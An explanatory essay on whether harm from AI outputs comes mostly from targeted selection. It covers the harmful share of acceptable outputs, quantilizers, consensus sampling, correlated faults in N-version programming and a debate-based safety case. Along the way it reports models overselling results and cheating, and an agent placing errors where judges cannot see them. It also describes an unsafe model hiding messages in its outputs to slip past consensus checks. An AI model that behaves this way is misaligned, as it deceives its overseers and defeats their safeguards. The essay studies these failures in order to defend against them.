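# Is harm from AI outputs mostly the product of targeted selection?

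## The claim, its terms and why it matters

AI systems now write programs, propose molecules, give advice and carry out tasks on computers, and someone has to decide whether to use the results. Several proposals for making that decision safely assume that, among the outputs that do the job, harmful ones are rare. If this is right, harm comes mainly from selection, meaning that a person or the system itself picks out the harmful outputs.

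Suppose a company needs a program to sort its customer records by date. Its engineers write two hundred tests and agree to run any program that passes them all. A great many programs would pass, and the company picks one blindly. That program may be unsafe to run, because the tests check only that the records come out in order. Some passing programs also leave a copy of the records in a public folder, or delete the oldest ones when the disk fills up. How many do so depends on where the programs come from. If the company draws from every text of a certain length that runs and passes, it will mostly get programs stuffed with arbitrary instructions, and nobody can predict what those do outside the tests. If it draws from what a competent programmer or a current AI model would write, it will get ordinary programs with the usual faults.

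### Terms

An *acceptance test* is the check that an output must pass before anyone uses it, such as the company's test suite, a score threshold or a reviewer's approval. An *acceptable output* is any output that passes, even though it may be harmful. The *base distribution* is the source of outputs before anyone selects among them, such as the ordinary samples a model gives in reply to a request.

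The *harmful share*, written h, is the fraction of acceptable outputs that would cause a stated harm if used. With both probabilities referring to the base distribution,

h = P(harmful and acceptable) / P(acceptable).

Suppose a model writes 1,000 sorting programs, 400 pass the tests, and 20 of those 400 leak records. Then h is 5%. The 600 programs that failed don't count toward h, however dangerous they are. A stricter test can raise h. If the engineers add a speed requirement that eliminates 200 slow but harmless programs, 20 of the remaining 200 leak records, and h doubles to 10%.

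A small share of harmful replies can still mean a good deal of harm. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some queries a harmful reply appears only after 10,000 or more samples from the same model. That figure covers all replies, with no acceptance test applied. At a rate of one in 10,000, a service that answers such queries ten million times should produce about a thousand harmful replies.

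*Targeted selection* means choosing among acceptable outputs in a way that favours the harmful ones. A person, a model or an optimisation process can do it. The definition depends on the effect of the choice, so it covers cases in which nobody wants harm. For example, a company that always takes the fastest program may unknowingly favour programs that skip a safety check. *Aim* is narrower because it requires a person or a system to choose the harmful output for the effects it will have.

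### Slack and rarity

The core of the claim comes from two posts on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of AI safety discussion. Halberstadt (2021), in *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment*, considers a misaligned AI, one whose values differ from those of the people who use it, and separates two fears. The system might escape its channel, say by exploiting a hardware bug, and do things its designers never meant to be possible. Or it might stay inside the channel and give answers that lead to bad results. He treats escape as a computer security problem, extremely hard but familiar. He argues that bad answers arise only because the system has slack, meaning that where several answers would do, it can choose among them by its own values. In his example, which closely resembles the company's case, someone asks for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that it sorts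 correctly, and the system supplies a program that sorts the list but also starts a nuclear war.

Halberstadt's remedy is to remove the slack by asking only questions that have one right answer, which people can check, such as what the prime factors of a number are. In another design, the system looks for a proof or disproof of a statement, and an automatic checker releases only the verdict: proved true, proved false, or gave up. If the operators shut the system down whenever it gives up more than 1% of the time, it has almost no freedom to choose its output. Most useful requests, including requests for programs, have many right answers. For these, Halberstadt falls back on having the operators scramble each question so thoroughly that the system, though still able to choose among right answers, cannot tell what its answer will do in the world.

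Halberstadt's argument works as an argument about selection, at least given the perfect security he assumes throughout. When there is only one possible answer, nobody can choose a worse one, but that answer may still be harmful. The factors of a particular large number may be all that a thief needs to read someone's encrypted mail, and then the harmful share is 100% with no slack at all. Halberstadt could fairly reply that the fault lies with whoever asked for the factors. But his argument also doesn't establish how many of the acceptable sorting programs start wars. It could be one in a trillion or one in two, and the system would have slack either way.

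Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, fills that gap with an assumption. He imagines an oracle, a powerful system that returns very good solutions to any problem it is given but may also be pursuing another objective. He assumes that the set of dangerous satisfactory outputs, D, is much smaller than the set of all satisfactory outputs, S (|D| ≪ |S|). If every satisfactory output is equally likely, |D|/|S| is the harmful share. Fischer uses this assumption to build a method for getting usable answers from such an oracle by confining it to a random part of the possible outputs.

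He makes this assumption because the outputs in D are dangerous as a result of being highly optimised for a different purpose, and highly optimised outputs have to be rare. This relies on measuring a target's difficulty by the fraction of all possible outputs that hit it, with a smaller fraction meaning a harder target. A plan for taking over the world is extremely hard to devise, so texts that satisfy some modest request and also contain such a plan should be many orders of magnitude rarer than texts that only satisfy the request.

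Fischer attaches two conditions. The bar for a satisfactory output must be set so that most outputs above it are safe, and the task must not be too ambitious. He says it would go badly if we asked an AI running a paperclip factory for 10^30 paperclips, which at a gram each would weigh more than a hundred Earths. The first condition comes close to assuming the point in question, because measuring h is how we would find out whether such a bar exists for a given task.

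The step from "optimised for another purpose" to "dangerous" has a further difficulty. The argument shows that few outputs are dangerous because of what they are optimised for. It does not cover a program that leaks records because its author forgot to set a password. Critics emphasised this gap, and Fischer thinks ordinary precautions can close it. Counting possible outputs is also a problem, because no one draws from all possible texts with equal probability. Programmers and models repeat their habits, so a fault that is extremely rare among all possible programs may be common among the ones they write.

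### Three readings

The claim that harm comes from targeted selection can mean at least three things:

1. *Rarity*: most acceptable outputs are harmless, so h is small.
2. *Aim*: behind most of the harm that occurs, someone or something was aiming at it.
3. *Severity*: severe harm does not happen without aim, whatever may be true of lesser harm.

Rarity is about outputs, whether or not anyone uses them, while aim is about events and so depends on how many people or systems are trying to do harm. Rarity can therefore hold when the aim reading is false. Suppose companies run a million sorting programs, one acceptable program in a thousand leaks records, and in 100 cases an insider deliberately installs a leaky one. The other 999,900 programs are picked blindly, and about 1,000 of them leak. Rarity holds, since 99.9% of acceptable programs are harmless, but the aim reading is false, since insiders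 account for only 100 of about 1,100 leaks, or 9%. With 10,000 insiders instead of 100, about 91% of the leaks would be deliberate, even though the share of acceptable programs that leak would be the same.

In general, let a be the fraction of uses in which someone aims at harm, and suppose for simplicity that they always succeed. The aimed part of all harm is then

a / (a + (1 − a)h),

which exceeds one half when a is greater than h/(1 + h). For small h that is nearly h itself. Deliberate harm predominates, roughly, when people who aim at it are more common than harmful outputs are. The aim reading can even be true where rarity is false. If 60% of acceptable programs leak and insiders make half of all the choices, 500,000 leaks are deliberate and 300,000 are not.

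Harm without aim can be ordinary. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for harm done by AI agents that write and run code, counts an outcome as unintended if the user did not ask for it, a careful agent could have finished the job without it, and it came about through something like a misread instruction or too free a use of delegated control. Its examples include overwriting unrelated files and corrupting input data. These criteria concern what the user intended. Meeting them does not by itself rule out aim, because an agent with a purpose of its own could cause the same damage.

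*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed defence of the severity reading. It proposes an AI that only estimates how likely statements are to be true, and asks how probable it is that training produces a dangerous one by accident. This probability applies to whole trained systems rather than single outputs. The paper considers harms that require many coordinated errors. It identifies intention statistically, as behaviour that reliably brings about what unaimed behaviour would reach only with vanishing probability. Its main theorem bounds the probability of a dangerous system by the product of two factors. The first is the largest fraction of dangerous systems, before training, among systems that predict about equally well. The second is the most by which training can multiply that fraction. The paper argues that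 both are small if training never rewards a system for the consequences of its predictions.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the scale with a predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to 100 initially healthy users would require the predictor to misjudge 100 critical replies for each of them. If each error has a probability of one in a hundred and the errors are independent, the probability of all 10,000 is 10^−20000. Bengio and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and do not assume independence in the theorem. Without independence, the probability could be far higher. If one false belief, such as the belief that a certain kind of encouragement is harmless, produces all 10,000 errors, then the relevant probability is that of holding the belief, which might well be one in a hundred.

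They also set aside honest, uncoordinated mistakes and deliberate misuse by people, and restrict the argument to harms that chance could not achieve. Within those limits the severity reading is plausible, but it is also nearly true by definition. The argument does not cover a severe accident caused by a single error, such as one wrong command that wipes a hospital's records. The severity reading can therefore hold for a slow campaign against many users but not for the hospital's accident, which would count against it even if 99% of all harm were deliberate.

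### What depends on the answer

The claim matters partly because it affects whether random choice protects anyone. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares random choice to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A blind pick is very likely fine, whereas a hard search for the best apple by a faulty measure may turn up only bad ones. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-scoring part of a base distribution, rely on this, and the same work asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. Consensus sampling, which favours outputs that several models would each have been likely to produce, has a similar limit. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) point out in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* that its guarantee means little unless the safe models among them rarely produce unsafe outputs. If one sorting program in a thousand leaks, a blind pick cuts an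 insider's near-certain success to 0.1%, but if 40% leak, the insider still succeeds 40% of the time, which no company would accept as a safeguard.

The answer also affects where effort should go. With 100 insiders, keeping them all away from the choice prevents 100 leaks, while better programming that halves the harmful share prevents about 500. But with 10,000 insiders, keeping them all away from the choice prevents about twenty times as many leaks as better programming.

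The evidence so far leans towards ordinary error as the source of harm from AI systems themselves, but it doesn't settle the matter. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the errors of AI models into a systematic part and a part that varies from one attempt to the next. The balance between the two changed with model size in different ways across experiments, and they doubt that size alone will remove the variable part. They expect AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their measure is only indirect evidence about whether harm is targeted, because a model can make the same innocent mistake every time.

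*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports on work mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two Anthropic models that newer ones have since overtaken. The models oversold their results, passed over problems and, on very hard tasks, often cheated. The author suspects poor grading in training and a jumble of learned habits, and sees no coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. The evidence is one user's experience on unusually difficult tasks, and the author thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. The case is hard to classify as either aim or chance. Training had favoured work that looks good to a grader, but this selection took place before anyone generated an output, and it favoured passing the acceptance test. A guard against deliberate sabotage would therefore find nothing, though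 better grading might help a good deal.

### The order of the questions

Anyone testing the claim for a particular use should first name the harm, because h has no value until then. The share of sorting programs that leak records within a year, for example, is presumably far larger than the share that bring down the power grid. The next step is to measure h on the base distribution people will actually draw from, using the acceptance test they will actually apply. The search for targeted selection should come after this measurement, because multiplying h by the number of uses gives the harm to expect from blind picks. Without that figure, a hundred leaks could be the work of insiders or just bad luck. The final step is to check whether the task can be done harmlessly at all. A request for 10^30 paperclips may have no harmless way of succeeding, in which case it makes no difference who picks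 the output or how.

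## What a random choice removes and what it leaves

By definition, a blind pick from the acceptable outputs is harmful with probability h. Now give the choice to the worst possible selector, someone who can see every acceptable output, knows what each would do and wants the harm. If even one acceptable output is harmful, this person succeeds with probability 1, and nobody can do better than that. The *selection factor* is the probability of harm under selection divided by the probability of harm under a blind pick. Since the numerator cannot exceed 1,

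selection factor = P(harm under selection) / h ≤ 1/h.

Random choice can therefore cut the probability of harm by a factor of 1/h at most.

Suppose h is 0.793, the insecure share in one measurement of working code written by AI. The worst selector does harm every time and a blind pick does harm 79.3% of the time, so the factor is 1/0.793, or 1.26. If h is one in a million, the factor is one million, and a blind pick does harm so rarely that most companies would never see it happen.

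The base-2 logarithm of the factor measures selection in bits. Each bit corresponds to a yes-or-no question that halves the candidates. Singling out one output in a million takes about 20 bits, while going from 79.3% to certainty takes about 0.3.

Real selectors usually see only some of the outputs. A person who searches n random acceptable outputs for a harmful one finds one with probability 1 − (1 − h)^n. When h is one in a million, searching a thousand programs gives about one chance in a thousand, and searching a million still gives only 63%. When h is 0.793, searching three programs gives 99%. Limiting how many candidates anyone may see therefore protects well when harmful outputs are rare, but hardly at all when they are common.

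So far all harms count the same. To bring in severity, let c be the average damage that a harmful acceptable output does, and C the damage that the worst one does. A blind pick does expected damage of h × c and the worst selector does C, so selection can multiply the expected damage by

(1/h) × (C/c),

which may be far more than 1/h. Suppose that 79.3% of acceptable programs have a flaw that costs $1,000 and that one program in a million has a flaw that costs $1 billion. A blind pick costs about $1,793 on average. The worst selector costs the company $1 billion, more than half a million times as much, although he has raised the probability of some harm or other by only 26%. It is better to treat the two flaws as separate harms, each with its own h. For the expensive flaw h is one in a million, and blind choice helps enormously. Even so, that flaw contributes $1,000 of the $1,793, so a harm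 can be very rare and still make up most of what a blind pick costs.

### Picking at random from the best

Few users want a blind pick. Among the programs that pass, they would like the fastest or the cheapest, but always taking the top scorer can itself be targeted selection. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a compromise. According to MIRI's *New paper*, it works like this:

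1. Take a base distribution, such as the programs a competent person might write, each weighted by how likely that person is to write it.
2. Rank the programs by a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for what the user wants, such as speed.
3. Keep the best-scoring programs until their combined probability reaches q, say one tenth.
4. Draw one of these at random, with the same relative odds as in the base distribution.

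With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it gets closer to always picking the best output that distribution can produce.

The safety property has a short proof. Let p(y) be the probability of output y in the base distribution. The outputs that make the cut have a combined probability of q, so scaling them up to a total of 1 multiplies each by 1/q. Outputs below the cut get zero, and an output that straddles it gets whatever remains, which is no more than p(y)/q. So no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If each output does some amount of damage, zero or more, then the sum of damage times probability over all outputs is at most 1/q times as large under the quantilizer as under the base distribution. That is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The argument works for every possible assignment of damage, so nobody has to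 know which outputs are harmful.

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution's outputs. If a share h of the base distribution is harmful, the pick is harmful with probability at most h/q. When nearly all base outputs are acceptable, this bound can be small. For example, it is one in 10,000 if h is one in a million and q is 0.01. But if h is 0.793, the bound is above 1 for any q below 0.793 and guarantees nothing. A quantilizer offers a guarantee only when q is larger than h.

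The same bound applies to an acceptance test. Picking at random from the outputs that pass is equivalent to using a quantilizer whose q is the pass rate, so h is at most the harmful fraction of all outputs divided by the pass rate. If one output in 10,000 is harmful and 40% pass, h is at most one in 4,000. If only one in 1,000 passes, h could be as high as one in ten. A low rate of harm in ordinary samples is therefore much weaker evidence of safety when the test is very demanding.

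Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on expected damage gets a higher average score. If a rule must keep expected damage within 1/q times that of the base distribution, wherever the damage falls, it cannot make any output more than 1/q times as likely as it was there, because all the damage might come from that one output. To get the highest average score under this cap, a rule must give the top output as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that maximising a weighted sum of the score and closeness to the base distribution seems similar but lacks this protection. A system that does this usually settles on one output. If that output was extremely unlikely in the base distribution,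 even enormous damage from it would barely have raised the average there.

Hidden benefits cause a further problem, which Carey works out formally, because they can offset hidden damage in an average. Suppose 90% of the base distribution's outputs have a hidden benefit of 10, on some scale, and the other 10% do hidden damage of 100. The average damage is 1, which would suggest that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will do at most 10. But if the damaging tenth are also the top scorers, the quantilizer draws only from them and does damage of 100 every time. The guarantee weakens as the possible hidden benefit grows, and it disappears if that benefit has no limit. A measured share of harmful outputs avoids the problem, because benefits don't offset harms in it, but a track record of average results does not.

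Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty proxy scores. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but the score rewarded it for being far to the right, and an agent that maximised the score stayed on the right-hand hill. The quantilizers got better true results than the score-maximising agents in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of human players (q = 1), they did clearly better in one task and somewhat worse in the other two. The experiments were small and the quantilizers approximate, but the results suggest that q = 1 can be the best setting as well as the safest.

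Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee much more. If a system makes t decisions and quantilizes each one separately, a particular sequence of choices can become (1/q)^t times likelier. With q = 0.1, six decisions can make a sequence a million times likelier. Suppose a company runs two programs together, and records leak only if both are among the fastest eighth of acceptable programs. If the company picks both programs at random, the records leak one time in 64. If it quantilizes each choice by speed with q = 1/8, both programs always come from the fastest eighth, and the records always leak. Quantilizing the pair as a single choice would make a leak at most 8 times likelier than picking at random.

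When each decision does damage separately, the total expected damage is at most 1/q times what the base distribution would have done. This limit doesn't cover damage that depends on how the decisions combine. A trading program might make a million decisions to buy or sell one share, each unremarkable on its own, and the sequence could still encode a computer virus.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post, argues that a quantilizer gains power only by losing safety. The natural way to build one is to draw many samples from a model trained on human text and keep the best. Plans that solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry are rare among those samples, and so are plans for taking over the world, so a smaller q makes both more likely to be chosen. The post adds that very unlikely samples may not resemble human work. For instance, the model might imitate a deceptive AI posing as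 a brilliant biologist. The gain in power is also modest for the amount of sampling, since a thousand samples provide only about 10 bits of selection.

A commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that search for the best action without a model to sample from, provided that the base distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. The commenter said they were never supposed to be safer than the model itself, and worried less about the trade-off than about base distributions that are unsafe from the start.

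The objection is correct about the guarantee, and the reply is correct about when the guarantee is worth having, which depends on how rare success is compared with harm. If one output in 100 does the job well and one in a million is harmful, q = 0.01 gets the job done with a risk of harm of at most one in 10,000. If only one output in ten million does the job, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. This is much the same restriction as Fischer's condition that the task must not be too ambitious. The actual risk may be well below the bound. For example, if a program's speed is unrelated to whether it leaks, the fastest tenth of programs leak as often as the others, and a company can get a fast program at no extra risk.

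### Agreement among several models

A quantilizer needs a base distribution that somebody trusts. Consensus sampling, the method of Kalai and colleagues, is meant for people who have several models and believe that some are safe, without knowing which. Let k be the number of models, s the number they believe to be safe, and R the number of attempts they allow. In each attempt the algorithm picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it. It then computes how likely each of the k models was to produce that same output, and accepts it with probability

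(average of the s smallest likelihoods) / (average of all k likelihoods).

If the algorithm rejects the output, it makes another attempt, and after R rejections it abstains and returns nothing.

Suppose there are three models, two of them safe. If all three give an output a likelihood of 1%, the ratio is 1 and the algorithm always accepts it. If one model gives it 30% and the other two give it 0.01%, the ratio is about one in a thousand. The algorithm will therefore almost always reject an output that only one model is likely to produce, whether that model is malicious or the most capable of the three.

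In a single attempt, the chance of drawing a given output is the average of all k likelihoods. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability cancels the denominator and leaves the average of the s smallest likelihoods. That average cannot be larger than the average over the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. Summing over all harmful outputs shows that each attempt returns a harmful one with a probability no greater than the average risk of the s safest models. With R attempts, the risk is at most R times that average. If the two safe models each produce a harmful output once in a million times and R = 5, the risk is at most five in a million, even if the third model produces only harmful outputs. As with quantilizers, nobody has to define harm in advance. But if the risk is 0.793 per model, the bound is useless from the second attempt on because it exceeds 100%,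 and even a single attempt may return a harmful output 79.3% of the time.

The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes abstains, and how often depends on how much the models overlap. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two likelihoods they assign. With three models, of which two are safe and overlap by 0.2, the probability of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9^R. That bound is 35% after ten attempts and about 0.5% after fifty, but fifty attempts also allow fifty times the risk of one. A user who runs the algorithm again whenever it abstains is raising R, perhaps without noticing.

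On long outputs, the overlap may be close to zero even among perfectly safe models, just as two good programmers almost never write the same 300 lines. Kalai and colleagues expect better results on narrow outputs such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. These are similar to questions with one right answer, where Halberstadt's account already leaves a model little room to choose among acceptable answers.

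In one experiment on consensus sampling, two sources produced ordinary images while a third hid a 20-digit card number in every image it made. Picking a source at random gives a tainted image a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained 37% of the time with one attempt and never with four. This was an easy case for a method that relies on agreement, because the two untainted sources were the same image model and so overlapped completely. Thirty prompts are also too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 12%.

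The other experiment used strings of 64 random bits, in which the unsafe source set some of the bits to a secret message. A uniformly random source produces a given 16-bit message in only one of every 65,536 strings on average, so consensus sampling can suppress it. A one-bit message appears in half of that source's strings, so the algorithm has little basis for rejecting it. Requiring agreement between sources removes harm specific to the unsafe source but lets through harm that the safe sources also produce.

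### Shared faults

If every acceptable output has the same fault, h is 1 and the selection factor is 1, so it makes no difference who chooses or how. Faults that many but not all outputs share are much more common. The classic evidence comes from *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. This helps if the teams make different mistakes.

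*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases, with a different set for each student so that a common test would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million more cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for a case differed from a reference program's.

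Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in more than 99% of cases. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a software engineering blog post, reports that at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Roughly half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had checked for this always involved both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

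Of the 27 acceptable programs, 21 have a fault that shows up within a million cases. If having any such fault counts as harm, h is 78%, and the worst selector can raise it by a factor of only 1.3. If the harm is instead failing on a random case, the average program fails about 700 times in a million and the worst failed 9,656 times, so deliberately choosing the worst one would multiply the failures by about 14.

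These figures don't depend on whether the programs fail on the same cases, because a single program picked at random fails just as often either way. Shared failures matter when people rely on several picks to protect them, by taking a vote, comparing two programs, or asking one model to check another's work.

Knight and Leveson considered several explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Or compilers and tests may catch the one-off slips and leave the common misconceptions. In that case an acceptance test makes the surviving programs more alike in their faults, and the 200-case test may have contributed to the result. Their finding showed that calculations based on independence make N-version systems look more reliable than they are. They stressed that it did not show N-version programming to be useless, and that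 they had studied only one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language on the original specification, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case test. In a million cases, they found 429 where two or more programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the programming language hardly helped. Shape of Code counts 426 cases of joint failure among the Pascal programs alone, 424 among the Python programs and 424 among the Rust programs, so at least 416 of the 429 cases made two or more programs fail in each language.

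Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, groups of three failed 131 times, and 68% of the groups never failed. If failures had been independent at the same rates, though, the groups would have averaged less than one failure per million cases. A threefold improvement is worthwhile if extra programs cost almost nothing, as they now do, but anyone who had assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

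Ron and colleagues trace most of the faults to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson had thought that none of their common faults came from ambiguity in the same specification. If Ron and colleagues are right, rewriting a few paragraphs of it would lower h for every program at once, which no method of choosing among programs can do.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, using twelve models and 224 programming-contest problems. They compared the improvement from voting with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Votes among five programs from a mixture of models raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the expected gain. When all the programs came from one model, the figure fell below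 30%.

The same pattern appears when models answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This is a problem for acceptance tests that use a second model as the judge. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

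Newer results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because an unexpected event makes all forecasters wrong together, however independently they think, and the human figure comes from earlier research.

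### Errors at random and errors in the worst place

Choosing a program at random prevents people from selecting the program but doesn't stop them from selecting the input. A program chosen at random from Knight and Leveson's 27 fails about 0.07% of the time on a random case, but 30% of the time on the two cases where eight programs failed together. Random radar data will almost never produce those two cases, but an enemy who can shape the data would look for them.

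An AI system could place its own errors in a similar way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) addresses this possibility. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. In training, two copies of the system debate whether an answer is right, a human or a simulated human judges the debate, and the winner gets the reward. This is meant to teach the agent to answer correctly in all but a small fraction ε of cases.

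Buhl and colleagues expect the judges' random mistakes to average out over training, but not their systematic ones. An argument that exploits a human bias wins repeatedly, so the agent learns to use it. Its remaining errors may then lie exactly where the judges cannot see them. Buhl and colleagues have no good way to tell where such errors would occur or what effects they would have, so they assume that every remaining error has the worst possible outcome.

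Suppose a research run consists of 1,000 actions and ε is 1%, so the agent makes about ten errors per run, and one possible error in a thousand would do serious damage. If the errors fall at random, about one run in a hundred goes seriously wrong. If the agent can choose which errors to make, all ten do serious damage in every run. Each error is then a thousand times as likely to do serious damage as a random one, and this ratio is the selection factor applied to errors instead of outputs.

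Under the worst-case assumption, safety depends on how many errors a disaster requires. Buhl and colleagues call this number Z and argue that the agent is very unlikely to commit Z bad actions in one run. If ten errors are expected, Z = 50 leaves a comfortable margin, but Z = 5 leaves none. The errors must also not cluster in a single run, since an average error rate of 1% over a hundred runs would allow one run made up entirely of errors. In their design, the agent keeps training while in use so that the error rate ε doesn't drift upwards, and the data centre resets between runs so that errors from different runs can't combine. Each finished paper must also pass several separate debates before anyone uses it.

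This assumption is harsh. A human research assistant who gets 1% of things wrong would fail the same test at Z = 5, yet laboratories employ such people because honest mistakes rarely combine to cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that human judges err less often on serious matters, so the errors that slip through would mostly be minor. If a system's errors are random, assuming the worst overstates the risk by as much as the selection factor. But anyone who wants to make a milder assumption needs evidence about where the errors fall, which even a very low error rate doesn't provide.

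The argument applies only to settings where no small number of actions can do great damage. In a hospital where one wrong command can wipe the records, Z is 1, and an agent that makes ten errors per run needs to place only one of them to do that damage.

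## How to estimate how often acceptable outputs are harmful

The protection that random choice offers depends on h, so anyone who means to rely on it has to measure h first. The steps go in this order:

1. Name the harm, and say how severe it must be to count.
2. Fix the acceptance test.
3. Draw requests from real use, generate outputs for them, and keep the outputs that pass.
4. Judge whether each of these is harmful.
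5. Report the rate with an interval.

Sampling comes after the definitions because an evaluator who has already seen the results can usually find a definition that gives a pleasing number.

### Fixing the harm and the test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model the company released in September, shows how much the severity threshold matters. OpenAI had the model work on 54,218 coding tasks in a simulation, and an automated monitor graded any misbehaviour on a scale up to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged 13.62% of the tasks (about one in seven) at level 1 or 2, for things like overstated success, but only 0.063% (about one in 1,600) at level 3 or above. If a definition is so vague that two people labelling the same outputs will disagree,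 it needs rewriting before anyone uses it to count harmful outputs.

Many published rates count every reply, including those that nobody would use. Dividing such a rate by the share of replies that pass an acceptance test gives only an upper limit on h, which could be zero if every harmful reply fails the test. Only running the test on the sampled outputs can narrow that range. A common mistake is to run a simplified version of the test that people actually apply, and the pass rate can reveal this. If 80% of the sampled programs pass, but only 40% of the programs in the company's daily work do, then either the test or the sample is wrong.

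### Drawing the sample

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests unreleased models on requests from real use. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. The share of replies with a given fault is their forecast of how often that fault will occur after release. They later measure the same share in real traffic and compare it with the forecast.

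Their forecasts for several GPT-5 models were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were more accurate on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Faults with changes that large matter most to someone deciding whether to release a model.

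The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had looked something up. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on its own real conversations, so that only the software around the model differed. Most of the largest errors remained, so the test setup had caused them rather than a change in what users asked. Anyone with a model already in service can run the same check before trusting a forecast for the next one.

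Sampling settings can cause a similar mismatch. Long (2026) points out in *Embracing Ambiguity* that evaluators typically test a handful of settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Settings with similar average results can have very different worst results, so a test should use the settings that users get.

Evaluators can also easily draw too few requests. Suppose an evaluator takes 30 requests, generates 100 outputs for each and finds no harm in any of the 3,000. If 2% of requests always produce a harmful output and the rest never do, h is 2%, but there is a 55% chance that the sample includes none of the harmful requests. The evaluator has effectively made only 30 observations. With one output for each of 3,000 requests, the evaluator would almost certainly have found harm. Breaking the results down by request exposes the problem, because harm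 from a few requests shows up as clusters.

No sample covers every kind of use. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, so their rates describe only the remaining ChatGPT conversations. Researchers outside OpenAI cannot sample those conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, which is accurate enough to tell a rare fault from a common one. Forecasts based on recent private data were off by a factor of 1.75.

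### Judging the outputs

Suppose 0.1% of acceptable outputs are harmful, and a judge, usually another AI model, catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 outputs, 100 are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless outputs. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct, or about 8%. Counting every flagged output as harmful would give a rate of 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate.

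If the judge's error rates are known, a formula corrects for them:

h = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

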